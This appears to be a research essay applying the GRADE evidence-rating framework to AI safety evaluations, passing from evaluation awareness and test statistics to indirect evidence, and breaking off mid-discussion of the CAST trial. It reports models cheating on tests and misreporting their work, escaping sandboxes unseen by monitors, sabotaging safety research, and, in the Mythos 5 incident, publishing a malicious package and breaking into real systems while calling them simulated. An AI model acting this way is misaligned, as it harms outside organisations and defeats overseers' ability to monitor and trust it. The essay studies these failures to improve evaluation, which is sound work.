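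How often a model suspects it is being tested also varies between scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview, also an older model, privately considered that it might be in a test, most often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. Evaluation results may therefore be most biased in the scenarios that matter most for safety.

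Raters then have to ask whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some prompts began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that a reassuring result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The effect may also vary by type of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had a limited effect on deception.

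Anthropic published little or no estimate of how awareness of being evaluated changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction, cheema complains. Without such estimates, even experts who see the same results can disagree about what they mean. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when investigators followed this up, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

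How far to rate down evidence depends on the test's result, and evidence of bad behaviour doesn't need rating down. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the July incident by simulating it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is similar to GRADE's rule on rating up an effect that appears despite opposing biases.

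Good behaviour under test calls for more caution. If a developer has varied the model's suspicion and found little change in its behaviour, as peralice did with Fable 5.1, raters have no reason to rate down. If the change is large, they should use the result from the less suspicious runs and take off one level, since the model was probably still somewhat suspicious in those runs. If nobody has published the effect, taking off two levels seems right. A behavioural test in which Mythos 5.2 did nothing wrong would then fall from high certainty to low. For a capability test, one level is probably enough unless there are signs that the model deliberately underperformed, because suspecting a test doesn't help a model to answer a hard virology question.

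### Weak elicitation, contamination and faulty graders

If a model fails a capability test under weak elicitation, the result is little evidence that it lacks the capability, just as a drug trial that finds no benefit reveals little about the drug if nurses gave half the planned dose. One cause of weak elicitation is testing only with the safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model tested this way can appear less dangerous than it would be once users discover a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards.

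A test can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, so anyone using it in an inability argument would have to defend that evidence as well as the test.

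Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or less dangerous than it is. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous, so a finding that it scored below the limit still holds. On a test of refusals, the model may have learned to refuse only those particular prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, another language or a code. Raters should therefore rate down a contaminated refusal test, but they need not rate down a contaminated knowledge test if the model scored below the limit.

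Developers sometimes disclose contamination. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information about it than OpenAI and Google did in the reports compared. Contamination would be rarer if an independent body kept test sets secret, as Kaur recommends.

Unlike an epidemiologist's instruments, an automated grader is usually the same kind of system as the one under test, a language model. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns that shared biases may inflate the apparent agreement between the two, and recommends choosing a grader from a different model family and checking its reliability. Human checks can also fail. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first took these for false alarms because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported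 numbers in its own code.

Graders that check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions may also become less reliable as models improve, because a grader has less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

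### Missing and unpublished results

AISI's December findings include an example of missing data. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which 凤凰网 reported were 64% of the total. If refusals count as runs without an escape, the rate is about 16%.

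Which figure to use depends on the question. The 45% figure is the right one for how well the monitor catches attempts. The 16% figure is closer to how often this model would escape unnoticed, but only if the model would also refuse in real use, where a slightly different instruction might remove the refusals. A safety case should give both figures. Uplift trials have the same problem when participants drop out. If the weakest participants in the group without AI leave, that group looks more capable and the uplift looks smaller.

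Unpublished results are harder to deal with. Much of the evidence in a developer's safety case would be small, industry-funded studies, the kind in which GRADE raters most suspect publication bias. Medical reviewers can also plot the results of many trials and look for a gap where the small unfavourable ones should be, but a safety case rarely has enough comparable evaluations for that. McCaslin and colleagues report that, when evaluating general capabilities, companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model in a way that overfits particular benchmarks, or compared a model with competitors' outdated scores. They worry that the same could happen with safety results.

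An evaluation is also easier to hide than a clinical trial. A trial takes years and involves hundreds of people, while a benchmark run may take an afternoon and leave no trace outside the company. To address this, Kaur proposes that developers register the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance. Without registration or outside access to the developer's logs, raters have little basis for ruling out publication bias.

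### Bias tools built for machine learning

Clinical bias tools are designed for studies that measure the effect of a treatment. Rezaee (2026) built SRB-6, a bias tool for comparisons between machine-learning systems, for *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language models can replace specialised models. Its six domains are the adequacy of the baseline, equal information for the systems compared, equal budgets, control of contamination, construct validity and the independence of the evaluators.

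Rezaee applied SRB-6 to 43 studies, which gave 258 ratings. Of these, 32% were low risk, 13% were high risk, and 55% were unclear because Rezaee could not establish the answer from the study. The worst domain was contamination, which 88% of studies did not mention, and 86% did not report enough to judge whether the budgets were equal. Only three studies had a low risk in at least four domains and a high risk in none. All three either removed parts of an existing system to see what changed or independently reanalysed earlier results.

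A single assessor made all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would agree. SRB-6 would also need changes before anyone used it on a safety case. It has no domain for evaluation awareness or elicitation, and it includes construct validity, which belongs under indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues warn that such items in a bias tool can lead raters to penalise the same flaw twice.

Rezaee stresses that "unclear" describes a study's reporting and not its quality, since a study that doesn't mention contamination may be free of it. That is fair in a literature review, but a rater of safety cases should be stricter. The developer bears the burden of proof and usually has the missing information, so an unclear rating on an important item should count as a high risk of bias.

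STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, would reduce the number of unclear ratings. It covers reports of benchmark tests for chemical and biological capabilities and asks for most of the facts that a rater needs:

- the exact model version, which safeguards were active and how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities
- the number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty
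- how the evaluators graded the answers, and whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones
- which results would have shown the developer's conclusion to be false, and whether the developer registered them in advance
- how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release

If a detail would help attackers, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) explicitly covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could meet every requirement by fully describing a bad test, and a rater would then have good grounds to rate the test down.

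### What a clean result shows

Suppose a developer puts 520 harmful requests to a model, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench, and gets no harmful output. If the model produces harmful output with probability p on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean run of n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

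(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives a bound just under 0.6%. Kaur's exact calculation gives one harmful output in 174 prompts. If users sent the model a million prompts like these, the clean test would be compatible with more than 5,000 harmful outputs.

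Kaur also calculates how much a clean run should change a rater's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the model has an unacceptable harm rate p_u or an acceptable one p_s. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean run is under each:

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result favours the acceptable rate. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005. The chance of a clean run of 520 prompts is about 59% at the unacceptable rate and 77% at the acceptable rate, so the ratio is 0.77. A rater who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the probability of the unacceptable rate at about 44%. Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If a model has the unacceptable rate and its developer can run the test twice with fresh prompts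 and publish only the better result, the developer has an 84% chance of getting a clean run to publish.

The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to reduce the odds of the unacceptable rate tenfold. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm's rate, so even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds of an unacceptable rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare per prompt, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

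How strong the evidence has to be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Comparing two models is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. A comparison using AdvBench would detect the change less than a quarter of the time. A report that a new model is "not significantly worse" than the last one on such a benchmark therefore shows very little.

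Under GRADE, raters would compare the upper bound with the limit in the target question. If the limit is one harmful output per 100 prompts, zero in 520 is enough and there is no reason to rate down. If it is one in 10,000, the bound is 57 times the limit. Guyatt and colleagues rate down at least one level when an interval crosses the threshold, and consider a second when raters could say, in plain language, only that something "may" be true. Rating down two levels would be right for the one-in-10,000 limit.

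GRADE guidance also covers confidence intervals that look more precise than they should. When a small study finds a very large effect, raters check whether it reached the optimal information size, roughly the number of participants that an adequately powered trial would need. Kaur's sample sizes could serve the same purpose for clean runs. For harms below the floor, Kaur would go further than GRADE by having the developer declare that clean results cannot certify safety and name the other evidence it relies on.

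### Why a good red team needs fewer trials

A benchmark of fixed prompts gives weak evidence about rare harms because an unsafe model would also pass nearly all of the prompts. A skilled red team adapts its attack to the model, so its failure can be much stronger evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose a team's full campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With harm rates of 0.001 per prompt for the unsafe model and 0.0005 for the acceptable one, that failed campaign gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts.

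The value of a failed campaign as evidence depends on the gap between the team's two success rates. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones provides no evidence when it fails, because it fails 10% of the time in both cases. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one from the more discriminating team. Raters need both rates, so developers who publish only an attack success rate don't give them enough information to grade the evidence.

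Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the first rate, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable. Still, a developer who could estimate both rates would have a good argument for giving a red team's failure a starting grade above very low, the grade for an uncontrolled case series.

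Evaluation awareness also weakens this evidence. If the real model behaves better because it suspects a test, while the control model behaves normally, the success rate against the control will be too high and the failed campaign will look more reassuring than it is.

### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that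 this correction is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final report.

Red-team campaigns can lead to a larger mistake in counting trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a new random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

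Published figures can also mix units, such as prompts and responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an early model, gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. Kaur points out that the rate per response is more relevant, because users receive individual responses, but that it can't be calculated from the published figures.

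Repeated runs of one task have a similar limit. In the test that led to the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the runs involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access and the usual cyber safeguards off. The interval therefore applies only to that setting, and how far the result applies elsewhere is a question of indirectness.

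Evaluation awareness can also undermine independence. If a model recognises a test and adopts one way of behaving throughout, thousands of clean prompts might all reflect that single choice. Kaur argues that all the results together could not contain more information than that choice, so adding prompts would hardly help. The formulas would still give a very small upper bound.

### When evaluations disagree

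If a developer cites several evaluations for one claim and their results differ, raters should first check that the evaluations address the same question. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models acting as coding assistants. AISI later found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this. These results are compatible because they concern different models, which are different interventions in GRADE's terms.

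The evidence on how readily Fable 5.2 cheats is conflicting. On a set of honeypots, peralice found that it cheated in about 10% of runs on average and hardly ever in most environments, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

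Guyatt and colleagues recommend that when studies differ in their risk of bias, raters should use only the low-risk ones if these provide substantial evidence and disagree with the high-risk ones. If the two groups agree, raters should use all the studies and not rate down for bias. The honeypots have the higher risk because the model can more easily recognise them, so the rule would favour the ordinary task. But one task, for which peralice had raised the target score, is hardly substantial evidence. It is more sensible to keep the honeypot results and rate them down for evaluation awareness. Taking off another level for inconsistency would penalise the same flaw twice, since awareness is the most likely reason for the disagreement.

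The average of 10% also hides large differences between environments, because most of the cheating came from two of them. In medicine, a pooled average is often a reasonable guide to what a patient can expect, but a claim that a model cannot do something is false if the model does it once. Suppose nine teams fail to get a dangerous capability out of a model and a tenth succeeds and reproduces the result. If the tenth team's method gives a false positive 1% of the time, then by Kaur's reasoning its result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. The nine failures reduce those odds only slightly if those teams' methods would usually miss the capability even when it was present.

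## Indirect evidence

Even an unbiased, precise evaluation can address the wrong question. A developer needs to know what will happen once the public has the finished model, but the evaluators may have tested an unfinished version, in English, on simulated computers, for two weeks. In GRADE, this mismatch is called indirectness.

### Comparing the study with the question

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio et al., 2025) has raters compare the best available studies with the target question one part at a time: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For each difference, raters judge how likely it is to change the size of the effect substantially. If a substantial change is likely, they rate the evidence down one level, or occasionally two. An obvious difference that probably doesn't matter does not lower the rating.

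Some parts cause trouble more often than others.

| Part of the question | Likelihood of rating down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Relative effects are usually similar in different kinds of patient |
| Intervention | Intermediate | It depends on the biology and on the size of the mismatch, such as how many patients stopped taking the drug |
| Comparison | Substantial | Researchers often test new drugs against a placebo or a poor older treatment when better ones exist |
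| Outcome | High | Treatments that improve a surrogate endpoint often fail to improve what matters to patients |

Raters compare the question with the study as it was carried out, which may differ from what the researchers planned. In a trial of bowel cancer screening, researchers assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited to a colonoscopy or not. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but in Poland only a third of the people invited took part. The trial is direct evidence for a health ministry planning to send out invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient who wants to know what a colonoscopy would do for them. An analysis of the Norwegian data estimated a 45% reduction for people who attend, although that figure has a higher risk of bias. An uplift trial whose participants hardly used the AI model is also indirect evidence, because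 the attackers who matter most would probably use it a great deal.

The direction of a mismatch can matter as much as its size. In some kidney cancer trials, patients whose disease progressed on an older drug, interferon-alfa, then received the newer drug sunitinib or a similar one. This should have made the two groups more alike, but the newer drugs still performed better. Switching could only have made their measured advantage smaller, so Guyatt and colleagues see no need to rate the evidence down.

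Poor comparators also bias results in a predictable direction. Of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, seven began enrolling patients into an inferior control treatment after another trial had shown that a better one existed. The drug industry was the main funder of all seven. A weak comparator makes a new drug look better, but in an uplift trial it makes a new AI model look more dangerous. If the control group has only a search engine, the result is probably an upper limit on how much the model adds to the AI tools people already have. Reviewers similarly took the result of a placebo-controlled trial of burosumab, a drug for a rare bone disease, as the largest difference to expect against standard care, and rated it down one level.

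### Two clinical cases

During the covid-19 pandemic, good evidence became indirect within months. Casirivimab and imdevimab, used together, and sotrovimab, used alone, are antibodies that neutralise the virus by attaching to its spike protein. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that they reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. Then the omicron variant and its descendants, which have a different spike protein, became dominant. The antibodies neutralised these variants much less effectively in laboratory tests, and nobody had run a trial in patients infected with them. The WHO panel concluded that the original trials were now only very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work in current patients, so it made strong recommendations against using them.

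The panel used laboratory results to explain why an earlier result no longer applied, without finding a new fault in the trials or waiting for one in which the drugs failed. Laboratory results would be poor evidence that a drug saves lives, but they were enough for this purpose. A developer could reason similarly when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. If the attack defeats the model's safeguards in laboratory tests, last year's red-team report is very indirect evidence about this year's attackers, even if nobody has yet used the attack to cause harm.

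In the second case, indirect evidence was better than the direct evidence. A review team wanted to know whether mechanical or animal-tissue replacement heart valves are better for patients who depend on dialysis. Only mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners. Observational studies comparing the two types in dialysis patients provided only very low certainty evidence about bleeding, one of the key outcomes. The team therefore pooled five randomised trials that compared the blood thinner warfarin with a placebo in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The team rated this evidence down one level for the difference in population, which left moderate certainty evidence that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

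The two cases had different results because their mechanisms differed. Warfarin probably causes bleeding whatever illness the patient has, whereas the antibodies worked by attaching to the protein that had changed. Guyatt and colleagues generally expect a drug's harms to carry over to patients with other conditions better than its benefits do, and would rate evidence of harm down once or not at all. A similar asymmetry makes sense for AI, but for a different reason. Because the developer has to show that the model is safe, evidence of danger from a related model should need less support than evidence of safety.

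### Safeguards, tools, languages and testers

Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards switched off. This mismatch with the deployed model does not weaken an inability argument, for the same reason that switching drugs did not weaken the case for sunitinib. If the model can't complete a task without safeguards, adding a filter won't enable it to. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to give evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

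Leaving a tool out of an evaluation usually makes a model look safer than it is. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window might succeed with a web browser and a place to run code. The code of practice requires evaluators to match the tools that the developer plans to offer. They must also match the tools that people already use with similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. If the evaluators did not match these tools, it seems right to lower the grade of the evidence for a claim of inability by one level. The same deduction is reasonable when a developer tests refusals only in English but claims that the model refuses in every language, because attackers have got past refusals by translating their requests.

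Testers stand in for attackers, and they may be less skilled. Samwald and colleagues require testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the risk scenario. Whether testers meet this requirement depends on which attackers the target question covers. If the attackers are biology graduates with no experience of dangerous pathogens, a failed attempt by professional virologists is reassuring, and raters have no reason to lower its rating. The same failure is much less reassuring if the attackers work for a state weapons programme.

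Raters should not count weak elicitation twice. It counts as risk of bias if the testers fell short of their own plan, and as indirectness if they carried out the plan well but real attackers would be more skilled.

### From the sandbox to real systems

A test environment can differ from the world in ways nobody thought to check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises where a model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret information. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Evaluators told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

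Anthropic considers the incident involving Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model planned to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It spent much of the session looking for an email address and phone number it could register with. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package before PyPI removed it. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

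Throughout the incident, the model wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic initially accepted this explanation but later decided that the reasoning was biased. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention the possibility but did not noticeably change what it did. It abandoned the original route only when the researchers inserted a clear statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

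Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Raters could have given those audits top ratings for bias and precision and still have been wrong about how the model would behave on the real internet.

The Mythos 5 incident also supports the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues not to dismiss harmful behaviour because a model thought it was in a simulation. The risk that a model will do harm by treating real systems as simulated is roughly a product of three numbers:

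risk per task = f × m × h

Here f is the share of tasks that put the model in such a position, for example because the task is impossible and it is unclear what the model is allowed to do. The variable m is the chance that the model then treats real systems as simulated, and h is the chance that it goes on to do something severely harmful.

A simulation can estimate only h. Anthropic built one based on the incidents and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that the situation was fake in some way. These rates probably overestimate harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment, so f is unknown, and the incidents establish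 only that m is above zero. Lowering the evidence's grade by two levels seems right for a claim about how often the model would cause harm in deployment.

The formula also leaves out other routes to the same harm. Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently assuming that the organisers had arranged permission.

The incidents are indirect evidence about the products Anthropic sells, which have safeguards. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents to test those safeguards. The cyber filters on Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half, so the reasoning had evidently caused it to miss many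 of them.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its follow-up tests only partly support this view. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox in about 60% of runs. Raters should therefore take the incidents seriously as evidence about ordinary use, perhaps rating them down one level because they happened in a different setting.

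### Do results carry over between models?

GRADE raters usually don't rate evidence down when the patients studied are somewhat older or sicker than the target population. Medicine has a long record of comparing groups of patients, and true differences in relative effect between them are uncommon. In a safety claim about how a model behaves, the model takes the place of the patient, and there is no comparable record for models. Anthropic's follow-up tests, which put eight of its models through the same simulated scenarios, are a start on one.

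| Model | Severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Neighbouring models often have quite different rates, contrary to medicine's default. Using Opus 4.8 to predict Mythos 5's rate in the cybersecurity exercise would have given less than half the true figure. A model's rate in one scenario is also a poor guide to its rate in another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 are close together in the first column, but one tried to leave the sandbox in about a third of runs and the other never did. Anthropic warns that the exact order of the models may depend on details of the automated auditor, but the largest gaps are probably too wide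 for those details to explain.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, are no more reliable. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. During reinforcement learning, Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 to 1.7, while Mythos 5.1's changed little, from 1.9 to 1.6. An early checkpoint would have been a fair substitute for the finished Mythos 5.1 but not for Opus 5, and nobody could have known this without testing the later versions.

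Small changes in training can also have a large effect on a model's behavior. In a scenario based on an incident involving OpenAI's models, none of the eight models attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. But a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in settings that encourage cheating on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

Findings about capabilities probably carry over between model versions better than findings about behaviour. If a model fails a hard chemistry test despite serious elicitation, a weaker model from the same family will very likely fail it too. Medicine's default is therefore reasonable for an inability argument when the tested model is clearly the more capable one. For claims about behaviour, the default should be reversed, so raters should take off at least one level for evidence from another version unless the developer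 has tested several versions and found stable results.

Developers can often avoid relying on evidence from an earlier version of a model, because they can usually rerun an automated test on the final version. A safety case that relies on results from an earlier version should explain why the developer did not rerun the test. Guideline panels for diabetes technology face a similar problem because glucose monitors keep improving, but they can't repeat every trial whenever a manufacturer updates a sensor. They have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them at a lower certainty.

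### The EU's rule on similarly safe models

The code of practice lets developers rely on evidence about another model under certain conditions. This rule is in the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission considers relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. If a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, the developer does not need independent external evaluators to test it for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may also not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

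The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, its scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- There are no known differences, for example in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

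The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

This is essentially GRADE's procedure, with medicine's default that old evidence keeps its full value unless there is a reason to expect a difference. The developer compares the two models part by part. The rule is sensible for capabilities. It also seems to prevent the slow drift that occurs when each model only has to match the last one, because a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that used the exemption presumably has not. The only exception is for models that were already on the market when the chapter appeared.

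The rule is less convincing for behaviour because its condition about differences covers only known differences. When Anthropic developed Mythos 5, it trained one version on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when the model met a legitimate obstacle, and another version without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and its scores were generally comparable to those of the earlier Mythos Preview. Staff found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Anthropic was choosing between versions rather than applying the EU rule, but its reasoning was similar, and the model it released behaved much worse despite the similar scores.

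Under GRADE, an assessor would also rate the evidence on the reference model itself. The code allows a model to qualify as a reference because it was on the market before July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The evidence on the reference model could therefore be of low certainty, and the new model's evidence can't be better than that. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, whereas the WHO panel reversed its advice on the antibodies without waiting for new trials.

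The code differs most from GRADE in when it allows indirect evidence. Guyatt and colleagues turn to indirect evidence when direct evidence is missing or of low certainty, whereas the code accepts it in place of an external evaluation that could have been done. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days are enough for most evaluations. Skipping the external evaluation may be proportionate for a small model that is plainly weaker than its predecessor. For a frontier model, the exemption should cover only capability tests, and external evaluators should still test how the model behaves.

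The same kind of inference is safer when it leads to more caution, because an error then results only in unnecessary safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) starts from three models whose developers had taken precautions because the models might help non-experts make biological weapons. A new model that performs similarly on biological benchmarks is presumed to need the same precautions, unless there is better evidence to the contrary, such as a laboratory uplift study.

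### Why raters should use indirect evidence anyway

Despite these problems, even very low certainty evidence is better than none, and indirect evidence can sometimes reach moderate certainty, as it did for the heart valves. A developer who ignores indirect evidence and says there is no evidence about how a new model will behave in the world would be making a mistake that Guyatt and colleagues consider common in guidelines. For example, a panel that finds no trials in children may declare that no evidence exists, although a paediatrician would look at the trials in adults. Older GRADE guidance, reproduced in MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, gives the example of the drug oseltamivir, which no trials had tested against avian flu, although trials against seasonal flu were available.

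Panels often use indirect evidence without saying so. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study which found that most recommendations labelled as expert opinion rested on indirect evidence. Labelling it as indirect lets readers see how far the inference extrapolates. Early in the pandemic, evidence from other patients with severe lung failure supported useful recommendations for covid-19, but the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, which also came from their use in other conditions, was misguided.

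For AI, a deliberate search for indirect evidence would cover earlier models, similar incidents at other companies and milder forms of the same behaviour. Anthropic had some such evidence about recklessness. It had seen Mythos Preview use low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials, and had described such behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This would have deserved a low rating at best as evidence that Mythos 5 would attack real companies, because it concerned a different model and a less serious act. It would still have been a reason to test Mythos 5 on an exercise with no permitted solution, a test Anthropic added to its audits only after the incidents.

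## Surrogate endpoints

GRADE raters most often find serious indirectness in the outcome measured, and almost every AI evaluation has this problem. Evaluators can't count the victims of an attack before a model is released, so they use surrogate endpoints such as test scores, refusals or completed laboratory tasks. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, and some patients have died as a result.

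### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each candidate and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so everyone in the main comparison had already had a good result on the surrogate endpoint.

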